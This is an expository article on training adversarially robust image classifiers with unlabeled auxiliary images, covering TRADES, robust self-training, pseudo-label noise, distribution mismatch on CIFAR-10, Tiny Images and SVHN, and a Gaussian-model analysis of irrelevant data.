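# Robustness gains from unlabeled data drawn from a different distribution

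## Adversarial robustness, unlabeled images and the kinds of mismatch

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from many thousands of pictures that people have labeled. They make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows the network can usually compute a change to a picture, too slight for a person to notice, that makes the network return a wrong class. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. A classifier is robust to the extent that perturbations up to a stated size don't change its answers.

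Adversarial robustness appears to require more training data than ordinary accuracy. Labeling images is expensive, but unlabeled images are almost free on the web, and in 2019 several groups independently began training robust classifiers partly on unlabeled images. These extra images, called auxiliary data, seldom come from the same distribution as the task's labeled images, called the target distribution. Theory and experiments have only partly established how much difference between the two distributions is tolerable.

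### Measuring robustness

A computer stores a color picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers. The most common limit on the attacker is an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, which means that once the numbers are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, none of them may change by more than 8/255, or 8 steps on the original scale. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 200, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208, and may change the other 1,023 pixels by as much at the same time.

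An ℓ2 bound limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a small image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

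Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. The ideal measure of robustness would be the share that it classifies correctly at every point within the bound. Nobody can check every point for a large network, so researchers run an attack and report robust accuracy under that attack, which is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This figure can only overestimate the ideal measure, since a better attack may find perturbations that a weaker one missed. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, ran two attacks on one publicly released model and measured 57.11% under the weaker attack and 52.58% under the stronger. Certified accuracy counts only the test images for which someone has proved that the model's answer is right and that no perturbation within the bound can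 change it. It can therefore be too low, because it leaves out images that are safe but that the proof method cannot handle.

### Training and certifying a robust model

Adversarial training is training on inputs that an attack has already perturbed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

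Here x is a picture, y its true label, θ the network's weights, S the set of allowed perturbations, and L the loss, a number that is high when the network gives little probability to the true label. The inner maximum is the attack. To approximate it, the training program starts from a random point within the bound, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has crossed the bound, and repeats. This is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at the 8/255 bound. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reported 62.5% at the same bound by also using 500,000 unlabeled images.

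TRADES, a loss function that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, separates being right from being stable:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The term L(f(x), y) is small when the network classifies the unaltered picture x correctly. The maximum penalizes any change in the network's output between x and a perturbed copy x′ within the bound ε, and 1/λ sets the weight of that penalty. Accuracy on unaltered pictures and stability under perturbation can conflict. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which the inputs lie on a line and the true label alternates in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker can push every input across a border, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier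 that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so its robust error is only 50%. The conflict is milder on CIFAR-10. When they raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

Randomized smoothing yields certificates. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture, runs an ordinary network on each copy, and returns the class that comes up most often. Suppose the commonest class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer then cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

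$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.32. The probabilities come from sampling, so the guarantee itself holds only with a chosen high probability. More noise buys a larger radius and costs accuracy. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of full-size photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 with a model whose clean accuracy was 67%; at radius 3.0 they certified 12%, with a noisier model whose clean accuracy was 44%.

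The same formula explains why certified results for small images are usually for smaller perturbations than attack-based results. An ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 on a 32 by 32 image, and with σ = 0.25 it requires the network to give the same label to about 96% of the noisy copies. Covering 8/255 with the same σ would take a radius of 1.74, so the network would have to give the same label to all but about two copies in a trillion, which no practical amount of sampling could establish.

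### Why robustness may take more data

An adversarially trained model can be robust on almost all of its training images and still fail on many new ones. Uesato and colleagues note that the 2017 CIFAR-10 model reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training set but 46% on the test set. The usual remedy for such a gap is more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) supports this remedy theoretically, using an idealized task in which the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. In this task, a single labeled example can be enough for good clean accuracy, but good robust accuracy requires significantly more.

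Carmon and colleagues saw a related pattern in real networks. When they trained on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy on test images fell toward the end of training while clean accuracy kept rising slowly. With the 500,000 extra images, robust accuracy no longer fell. This doesn't prove that a lack of data is the only obstacle to robustness. In 2019 they described the Gaussian task as the only known formal example of such a gap in data requirements. They also cited other theoretical work that attributes fragility to limits on computation, or to a conflict between accuracy and robustness in some settings, and more images would not obviously fix either problem.

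### The part of the risk that contains no label

The case for leaving the extra pictures unlabeled rests on a short piece of algebra. Adversarial risk is the probability that some perturbation within the bound leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues bound it by a sum of two terms:

$$R_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big]}_{\text{classification}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Pr\big[\exists\,x'\in N_\epsilon(x):\ f(x')\neq f(x)\big]}_{\text{smoothness}}$$

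N_ε(x) is the set of pictures within the bound around x. The inequality holds because it holds for each picture. If the classifier is wrong on the unaltered picture, the classification term counts the error. If it is right, an attacker can succeed only by finding an x′ in N_ε(x) that the classifier assigns to a different class, and the smoothness term counts that event. Only the classification term uses the true label y, so smoothness can be measured with unlabeled pictures and the classifier's predictions on them.

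Zhang and colleagues split robust error exactly into ordinary error and boundary error, which counts the pictures that the classifier gets right but that a small perturbation can push into another class. Measuring boundary error takes labels, because one must know which pictures the classifier gets right. The smoothness term needs no labels because it counts unstable pictures whether the classifier is right or wrong on them, but this means that a picture that is both misclassified and unstable enters the bound twice. The overcount is modest for a reasonably accurate model. The 2017 model had 87% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy, which means 13 points of ordinary error and 41 points of boundary error. Its smoothness term on the same images must lie between 41 and 54 points. By either measure, instability accounts for most of the robust error, and unlabeled pictures can help reduce that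 instability.

Training still needs some labeled data to keep the classification term low, since a classifier that labels every image "frog" has a smoothness term of zero. The hope is that a modest labeled set can do this while a much larger unlabeled set makes the classifier stable. Training can penalize instability on the unlabeled images directly, as in the second half of the TRADES loss, or it can first use an ordinary classifier to predict their labels and then treat the predictions as true.

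Both probabilities still refer to pictures from the target distribution, because those are the pictures on which the classifier has to be robust. Averaging over pictures from another distribution measures the classifier's smoothness on that distribution instead. A network trained to be stable around web images of frogs will probably be more stable around CIFAR-10's frogs too, but the inequality does not guarantee this. Theory and experiments on mismatch have to establish how far stability carries over.

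### CIFAR-10, 80 Million Tiny Images and SVHN

Most of the early experiments used the same few collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its makers selected the images by hand from the far larger 80 Million Tiny Images and had people check them. The labelers' instructions, as summarized by Uesato and colleagues, excluded line drawings and called for a single instance of the object.

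Torralba, Fergus and Freeman describe the parent collection in *80 million tiny images*. They sent all the non-abstract nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English, to seven image search engines over eight months and shrank every result to 32 by 32 pixels. After they removed blank images and duplicates for the same noun, 79,302,017 images from 75,062 nouns remained. The nouns are loose labels at best, since in a hand-checked sample the share of images that matched their search word leveled off at around 44% beyond the first hundred results. The main experiments of 2019 depend on this collection, which its makers withdrew in 2020.

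The collection contains many images that could extend CIFAR-10, but they are a small fraction of the total. Carmon and colleagues count 78,712,306 images from keywords that do not occur in CIFAR-10, which leaves about 590,000, or less than 1%, from keywords that do. Even among those, the keyword is a poor guide to whether the image belongs to one of the ten classes.

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) is a dataset of photographed digits. It has a core training set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of about 531,000 easier ones, all labeled. Researchers can therefore train with and without the extra set's labels and measure how much the labels add.

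### Five kinds of mismatch

"Different distribution" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

Irrelevant images may be mixed in with useful ones. A keyword search for "deer" also returns hunters, logos and a brand of tractor. The relevant fraction (α) is the share of auxiliary images that carry signal about the target classes. An irrelevant image has no correct label within the task, so any class a program assigns to it is wrong. Filtering reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Carmon and colleagues used a trained classifier to pick the 500,000 most promising Tiny Images. On inspection, they found that many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed neither, and they estimated that 90% to 95% of all the selected images were relevant.

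In other cases every auxiliary image shows one of the target classes, but the images were collected differently from the target data. SVHN's extra set, for example, shows the same ten digits in easier pictures, and unfiltered web images of CIFAR-10's classes include the drawings and crowded scenes that the labelers rejected. Each such picture has a correct label, which a classifier trained on the target data will often predict, but the mismatch can still lower robust accuracy appreciably. Uesato and colleagues trained on 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images plus 32,000 unlabeled ones and obtained 54.1% robust accuracy when the unlabeled images came from CIFAR-10 itself, against 48.6% when they came from a filtered part of Tiny Images. With the 4,000 labeled images alone, the best method they compared reached 32.5%. Some of the 5.5-point difference between the two unlabeled sources must be due to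 irrelevant images that slipped through the filter, rather than to differences in collection.

Corrupted inputs are degraded images of the right classes, such as house numbers blurred by a moving camera or photographs with sensor noise or heavy compression. A person could often still name the class, but the pixel statistics differ from those of the target images, and a network trained on sharp pictures will guess more labels wrongly. Differences in resolution can cause the same kind of mismatch. Torralba and colleagues found that people's accuracy at recognizing scenes in color dropped by only 7% when the pictures were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images were shrunk in the same way, so resolution causes no mismatch between them, but large photographs from a new source would have to be shrunk too.

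An auxiliary set may also share no classes with the task, for example when images of house numbers are added to the training of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The relevant fraction, in the sense of class signal, is then zero, and guessing labels seems to make little sense. The smoothness term is still well defined on these images, since it measures only whether the classifier's answer, right or wrong, stays the same when the image is perturbed. Whether stability learned on house numbers helps on CIFAR-10 images is an empirical question.

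Generated images come from a model trained to imitate a set of pictures, such as CIFAR-10's own training images. They can be numerous and can be generated for a chosen class, so few are plainly irrelevant. The mismatch comes from the generator's errors, such as artefacts that no camera produces or a narrower range of poses and backgrounds than real pictures have. If the generator was trained only on the labeled training set, its images also add no new observations of the world, whereas even a badly filtered web search does.

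Real collections often combine several kinds of mismatch. The 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues selected include irrelevant pictures, and the relevant ones never passed CIFAR-10's human check. Any gain or loss measured on such a set reflects both differences, and separating their effects takes an experiment that varies one and holds the other fixed.

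## Training on labeled and pseudo-labeled images together

A pseudo-label is the class that a model trained on the labeled images assigns to an unlabeled image. Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. both train robust models on pseudo-labeled images. Their methods differ mainly in the loss, so a wrong pseudo-label affects training differently in each.

### Robust self-training

The method of Carmon and colleagues, robust self-training, has three steps:

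1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images x_i with their labels y_i, without any attack.
2. Run this classifier on every auxiliary image x̃_i and store the most probable class as the pseudo-label ỹ_i.
3. Train a second network on both sets with a robust loss. Let S_lab(θ) be that loss added up over the labeled images, and S_aux(θ) the same loss added up over the auxiliary images with their pseudo-labels. Training looks for the weights θ that make this total smallest:

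$$S_{\text{lab}}(\theta)+w\,S_{\text{aux}}(\theta)$$

The weight w sets how much one auxiliary image counts relative to one labeled image.

The two networks are trained differently because the first only has to label unaltered images. Only its clean accuracy matters, and robust training tends to lower clean accuracy. The pseudo-labeler for CIFAR-10 classified 96.0% of the test images correctly. A TRADES model trained on the same labeled images had a clean accuracy of 84.9%, so its error rate was almost four times as high.

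The robust loss is a form of TRADES:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x,y)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

Here p_θ(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to class y given x. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the network's output is the same for x and x′ and grows as the two outputs differ more. The factor β corresponds to 1/λ in TRADES, and Carmon and colleagues set it to 6. They approximated the maximum with ten steps of projected gradient descent inside the 8/255 bound. For certified robustness, they replaced the maximum with an average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, then smoothed the finished network.

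Both stages used a Wide ResNet 28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers that are ten times as wide as in the basic design. Each training batch held 128 labeled and 128 auxiliary images, so the two sets counted equally overall. Because there were 50,000 labeled and 500,000 auxiliary images, each auxiliary image counted a tenth as much as a labeled one, which amounts to w = 0.1. Over the 39,000 batches of adversarial training, each CIFAR-10 image appeared about 100 times and each auxiliary image about 10 times. Carmon and colleagues favor the labeled images because they may be more relevant to the task and their labels are usually more accurate. For SVHN, where every extra image shows a digit, they set w to 1.

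*Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) still follows the same steps, which it calls semi-supervised adversarial training, and notes that researchers usually assume the auxiliary distribution is similar, but not identical, to that of the labeled images.

### Fixed targets, online targets and both

Uesato and colleagues' method, unsupervised adversarial training, has three variants, which differ in what the network's output on a perturbed auxiliary image has to match.

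With fixed targets, the output has to match a stored pseudo-label ŷ(x) from an ordinary classifier:

$$L_{\text{fixed}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(\hat y(x)\mid x')\big]$$

This is plain adversarial training with the pseudo-label in place of the true one. With online targets, the output has to match whatever the network currently returns for the unaltered picture:

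$$L_{\text{online}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

Here θ̂ is a copy of the current weights that stays constant during the update, so the update can move the output at x′ toward the output at x but not the reverse. The combined variant, UAT++, adds five times the online loss to the fixed-target loss.

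The frozen copy guards against a degenerate solution. When Uesato and colleagues used neither a frozen copy nor fixed targets, the network learned to give every class the same probability on the auxiliary images. This output is stable but uninformative, and accuracy on test images stayed near chance even without an attack. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to their setup, and it probably is, since Carmon and colleagues trained a similar model without freezing the copy and still obtained 83.2% clean accuracy.

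Fixed targets did better than online targets on CIFAR-10 whenever there were many auxiliary images. In the experiment with 4,000 labels, online targets raised robust accuracy 12.9 points above the best result from labeled images alone, and UAT++ raised it 21.6 points. Carmon and colleagues found a similar gap with their 500,000 Tiny Images. When they applied only the stability penalty to those images, without pseudo-labels, robust accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 62.5% for robust self-training. They attribute this to the pseudo-labels already being quite accurate, whereas a robust network never reaches a high enough clean accuracy to provide good targets for its own training. On SVHN, where robust networks are more accurate, Uesato and colleagues saw little difference between fixed and online targets.

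Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, used the single class the network currently ranks highest as the target for each unlabeled image. They kept the labels of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the rest of the training set unlabeled. Adding the unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 37.5% to 42.5%, while a model trained with all 50,000 labels reached 50.0%. With only 5,000 labels, the gain shrank to 3 points. Training became hard to stabilize when they gave the unlabeled loss more than half the weight of the labeled loss. The strength of the attack used during training mattered even more. With a single-step attack instead of a seven-step one, the 5,000-label model had a robust accuracy of 0.12%.

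### The effect of a wrong pseudo-label

Suppose an auxiliary image shows a deer, but its stored pseudo-label is "horse". The network being trained gives the image a probability of 0.7 for deer, 0.2 for horse and 0.1 for all other classes combined. The worst perturbation the attack finds changes these probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

In robust self-training, the label term of the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. With the correct pseudo-label, it would have been −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The stability term is 6 × 0.21, or about 1.25, in either case, because it compares the network's two outputs and does not use the label. The wrong label therefore trains the network to predict "horse", but the network still learns to give the same answer for the picture and its perturbed copies.

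When a pseudo-label is wrong and stays fixed during training, the network learns both the error and resistance to perturbations. Suppose an image is wrongly labeled "horse." The attack searches for the perturbation that makes "horse" least probable, and the update then raises the probability of "horse" at that point. If training succeeds, the network returns "horse" everywhere within the bound, so an attacker limited to that bound can't change the wrong answer.

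With online targets, the network is trained to match its own output for the unaltered picture instead of the stored label. In this example, that output favors the correct class. If it had favored "horse", the network would have learned to keep giving that wrong answer when the picture was altered, and only the labeled images could have corrected it. UAT++ uses both kinds of target, which conflict when the stored label and the current output disagree, but it still outperformed either variant alone. One reason may be that the online loss makes memorization harder. By the end of training, networks with fixed targets alone were robust on nearly 100% of their training images, while those with the online loss stayed below 80%.

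A pseudo-label can also misdirect the attack, since it determines which class the perturbation moves the image away from. This seems to have little effect on robustness. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the unlabeled images come from the distribution where the model has to perform well. There, perturbations computed from pseudo-labels gave almost the same robustness as those computed from true labels, presumably because both push the image toward some wrong class.

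### Gains on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues reached 62.5% robust accuracy by adding 500,000 Tiny Images that a separate classifier had selected, compared with 55.4% for the TRADES model trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Both figures are for the strongest attack they tried on each model. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Results varied by about 0.1 points or less across three training runs, and the advantage held for smaller and larger perturbations.

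Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the TRADES model was larger. When Carmon and colleagues retrained TRADES on their own 28-layer network and stopped before robust accuracy began to decline, they obtained 54.1%. The extra images alone don't improve robustness either. Ordinary self-training with the same 500,000 images raised clean accuracy from 96.0% to 96.4% but left robust accuracy at zero.

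The 7.1-point gain combines a drop in ordinary error with a drop in boundary error, which counts only the images the model gets wrong because of a perturbation. Ordinary error fell by 4.8 points, from 15.1% to 10.3%, and boundary error fell by 2.3 points, from 29.5% to 27.2%. The model trained without pseudo-labels had a boundary error of 26.7%, slightly better than that of robust self-training, but an ordinary error of 16.8%. So the stability penalty alone was enough to reduce instability, and the pseudo-labels helped mostly by raising clean accuracy. The exact split would change with β, since a model can trade clean accuracy for stability. Still, the split suggests that the smoothness argument, which motivated the use of unlabeled images, explains only part of why robust self-training worked so well on CIFAR-10.

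The certified gain is smaller but doesn't depend on the choice of attack. With noise-based training, certified accuracy for ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. The baseline was the same network trained the same way on only the 50,000 labeled images. At other radii, certified accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points.

Uesato and colleagues provide a partial replication, with a different loss, different networks and a different selection of Tiny Images. Carmon and colleagues compared the two groups' best models under the same attack and found them about a point apart. They could not tell which loss was better because the setups differed in so many ways.

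These results date from 2019, and training on generated images has since produced higher robust accuracy with the same network architecture. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports 67.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a Wide ResNet 28-10 trained with images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. Accuracy rose to 67.9% when the classifier also learned from the diffusion model's internal representations. Both figures were measured against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, so the improvement over 62.5% is probably larger than the difference between the numbers.

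### True labels against pseudo-labels on SVHN

Carmon and colleagues used SVHN to measure what they lost by training on pseudo-labels instead of true labels. They trained one set of models on the core images alone, a second on the core images plus the extra images with pseudo-labels, and a third on the core images plus the extra images with true labels. The attack bound was 4/255.

| Extra images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the robust model | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.435 | Clean accuracy with ordinary training |
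|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 94.7% | 65.0% | 96.6% |
| With pseudo-labels | 86.0% | 97.1% | 69.7% | 97.1% |
| With true labels | 86.4% | 97.5% | 70.0% | 98.2% |

On SVHN, adding half a million images with pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points, about 96% of the 11.1-point gain with true labels. In ordinary training, the gains were only 0.5 points with pseudo-labels and 1.6 with true labels. An ordinary classifier learns little from its own predictions, but a robust model can use them to become stable around the new images. The error breakdown supports this interpretation, since 8.3 of the 10.7 points came from lower boundary error, which reflects greater stability, and only 2.4 from higher clean accuracy.

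However, the comparison is a mild test of wrong labels, because the extra digits are easy to read and the pseudo-labeler mislabeled only 1.6% of them, or about 8,500 images. A much worse pseudo-labeler might have done more harm.

### Training with up to half the labels wrong

Uesato and colleagues directly tested the effect of worse labels. They took 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used half of them to train the pseudo-labeler. Of the other 20,000, they treated 4,000 as labeled and 16,000 as unlabeled, and trained robust models on these with fixed targets.

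They introduced errors in two ways. In the random condition, they replaced a chosen share of the correct labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. In the correlated condition, they trained the pseudo-labeler on fewer images, from 20,000 down to 500, which raised its error rate from 7% to 48%. The correlated condition is harder and more realistic. When half of the labels are wrong at random, each of the nine wrong classes receives only about 6% of the deer pictures, so "deer" remains by far the most common label for them. A poor classifier makes systematic mistakes that don't average out, such as labeling most deer in open fields as horses.

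Robust accuracy hardly changed as random label errors rose from 1% to 20%. When half the labels were wrong, it fell by less than 10 points but was still 8.0 points above the best method that used no unlabeled images. With correlated errors, it was nearly flat between 7% and 23% error, and at 48% it was still 6.3 points ahead. Ordinary training was far more sensitive to correlated errors, losing about 0.78 points of clean accuracy for each additional point of label error. Uesato and colleagues conclude that unlabeled images mainly help a model become stable, which does not require correct labels.

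An experiment by Carmon and colleagues that includes Tiny Images supports the same conclusion. They kept the labels of only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained the pseudo-labeler on those, and added the remaining CIFAR-10 images to the 500,000 unlabeled images from Tiny Images. The resulting model was more robust than the TRADES model trained on all 50,000 labels. With 2,000 labels, it fell about 2 points short of the TRADES model. However, the classifier that selected the Tiny Images had been trained on every CIFAR-10 label, so these label counts understate how many the whole procedure needs.

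In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), networks trained on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels reached their best test accuracy before they had fitted those labels, and adversarial training failed to converge when 80% of the labels were wrong. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when a network memorizes wrong labels, its error under attack grows much faster than its ordinary error. *NoiLIn* (2021), however, describes a method that injects wrong labels into adversarial training, at rates of 40% or more, to reduce overfitting. These findings are compatible if the damage comes from memorizing wrong labels rather than merely training on them. To fit a mislabeled picture, a network has to assign the wrong class to a small region around it, which makes correctly labeled pictures near that region easy to attack.

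### Wrong labels and wrong images

In the experiment with up to half the labels wrong, every image came from CIFAR-10, so the network became stable on images like those in the test set even when it learned the wrong class for thousands of training images. An image from another distribution can be labeled correctly and still train the network to be stable on images that matter less for the test.

Uesato and colleagues suspected that label noise did little harm and that the shift in distribution did more, so when they moved from CIFAR-10 images to Tiny Images, they reduced the weight of each auxiliary image to one eighth of a labeled image's weight. Their results don't settle whether they were right. In the experiment with 4,000 labels, robust accuracy was 5.5 points lower with Tiny Images than with CIFAR-10 images. Nobody has checked the classes of those Tiny Images, so the error rate of their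 pseudo-labels is unknown. If the label-noise results carry over, that rate would have to be well above 20% for wrong labels alone to explain the drop. This is possible, because the filter let some irrelevant images through.

SVHN has the opposite limitation. Its extra images have true labels, and using these instead of pseudo-labels gained only 0.4 points, so wrong labels did little harm there. But the extra images are also easier than the core set, and measuring how much harm that does would require another half million digits collected in the same way as the core set. None are available.

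In practice the two problems tend to occur together, since a classifier makes more mistakes on unfamiliar images. *C-Score* (2026), a paper on ordinary learning from partly labeled data, points out that a model's confidence can become an unreliable measure of pseudo-label quality when the unlabeled images come from outside the target distribution. Discarding the least confident pseudo-labels will then miss some of the errors.

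Experiments with generated images offer some evidence about the effect of image quality separate from that of wrong labels, because wrong labels are less likely when a generator produces each image for a chosen class. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews earlier experiments of this kind and notes that low-quality generated images limit how much additional data can improve robustness.

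## How much mismatch a Gaussian model tolerates

In a mathematical model, unlike in an experiment with real images, researchers can shift the auxiliary data by an exact amount and calculate the effect on the classifier. The usual model is the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, in which each of two classes is a cloud of points. It is much simpler than CIFAR-10, but researchers can use it to derive definite results about the effects of irrelevant images and of auxiliary examples that lie in the wrong place for their class.

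### Two Gaussian classes and an averaging classifier

An input x is a list of d numbers. Its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs with label y scatter around the point yμ with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The two class means, μ and −μ, therefore lie on opposite sides of the origin. A linear classifier with weights θ returns the sign of θᵀx, the weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The simplest way to learn θ from n labeled examples is to average them after flipping the negative ones:

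$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i$$

After the flip, every example is a noisy copy of μ, so the average approaches μ as n grows.

The robust error of any such classifier has an exact formula. An attacker with an ℓ∞ bound of ε does the most damage by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction that hurts, which lowers the score yθᵀx by ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Before the attack, the score follows a normal distribution with mean μᵀθ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. The robust error is therefore

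$$\text{err}_{\text{rob}}(\theta)=Q\left(\frac{\mu^{\top}\theta-\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With ε = 0, the formula gives the ordinary error. No attack search is necessary, and the result is exact.

Carmon and colleagues scale the model to make the gap between clean and robust accuracy easy to see. They set ‖μ‖² = d, σ = (n₀d)^{1/4} and ε ≤ 1/2, where n₀ labels are enough for a clean error of at most one third. For example, if d = 10,000, n₀ = 1, ε = 0.4 and every coordinate of μ is 1, then the noise σ is 10, ten times the signal in any one coordinate. A single labeled example typically gives a clean accuracy of about 84%, because 10,000 weak signals add up, but a robust accuracy of only about 1%. Ten labels give 99.9% clean accuracy and 43% robust accuracy. Reducing the robust error to 0.1% takes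 about 64 labels.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method faces this gap. When the class means are themselves random, any method trained on fewer than n₀ε²√(d/n₀)/(8 log d) labeled examples has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is about as bad as guessing. Carmon and colleagues proved that unlabeled examples from the same distribution can close the gap. With n₀ labels, averaging 288n₀ε²√(d/n₀) pseudo-labeled examples gives an expected robust error of at most 0.1%, provided that ε²√(d/n₀) is large enough. The constant 288 is larger than necessary, since it gives 4,608 unlabeled examples in the case above, while a direct calculation with the error formula gives about 145.

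Self-training works here even though the pseudo-labeler is poor. Trained on one labeled example, it mislabels about 16% of the unlabeled examples. Each wrong label adds −μ to the sum instead of μ, so the average contains 0.68μ instead of μ. This shorter vector has the same direction as μ, and a linear classifier depends only on direction. The noise in the average shrinks as the number of examples grows.

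### Irrelevant images

Carmon and colleagues model an irrelevant image as a point with noise but no signal, centered at the origin, midway between the two classes. Suppose that a fraction α of the ñ unlabeled examples is relevant. The pseudo-labeler still assigns every point to a class, and the averaging classifier becomes

$$\hat\theta_{\text{final}}=\underbrace{\alpha\gamma\,\mu}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\bar\varepsilon}_{\text{noise}}$$

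Here ε̄ is the examples' average noise after the program flips the sign of those with pseudo-label −1. The factor γ is the share of relevant examples with correct pseudo-labels minus the share with wrong ones.

The irrelevant points multiply the signal by α but add as much noise as the relevant ones. The signal has length αγ√d and the noise about σ√(d/ñ), so the signal-to-noise ratio is about αγ√ñ/σ. To keep this ratio fixed as α falls, ñ has to grow as 1/α², which means the number of relevant examples, αñ, grows as 1/α.

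Suppose that 10,000 unlabeled images would be enough if all were relevant. If only half are relevant (α = 0.5), it takes 40,000 images, four times as many, of which 20,000 are relevant. If only a tenth are relevant (α = 0.1), it takes a million, 100 times as many, of which 100,000 are relevant. That is ten times the number of relevant images needed when all are relevant, because the other 900,000 add noise.

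Carmon and colleagues prove that if ñ is at least 288n₀ε²√(d/n₀)/α², the expected robust error is at most 0.1%. They also prove that if ñ is below a small constant times n₀ε²√(d/n₀)/α² and every coordinate of the mean μ equals 1, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d). The ñ needed for self-training with the averaging classifier therefore grows as 1/α², and a sharper proof could improve only the constants. This limit does not apply to every method, since one that identified and discarded some of the irrelevant points before averaging would have a higher α.

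The formula also implies that, in this model, ñ images with relevant fraction α are worth as much as α²ñ relevant ones. The 500,000 selected Tiny Images, an estimated 90% to 95% of which are relevant, would be worth between 405,000 and 451,000 relevant images, a small loss. The full collection of 79 million images would be worth at most about 4,400, because no more than 0.75% of them come from keywords that occur in CIFAR-10.

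The rule underestimates the number of images needed when α is very low. A pseudo-labeler can sort irrelevant points only by their noise along its own direction. The averaging step flips the points labeled negative, so this part of the noise always points the same way and doesn't cancel. The final classifier therefore partly copies the pseudo-labeler's direction, including its errors, however many images there are. In the example with 10,000 coordinates and one label, halving α raises the requirement from 145 images to about 580, as the rule predicts. At α = 0.1, the rule gives 14,500, but a direct calculation gives more than twice as many. Even with unlimited images, the final direction stays about 45 degrees away from μ, still much closer than the pseudo-labeler's 84 degrees. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring α²√(d/n₀) to exceed a constant.

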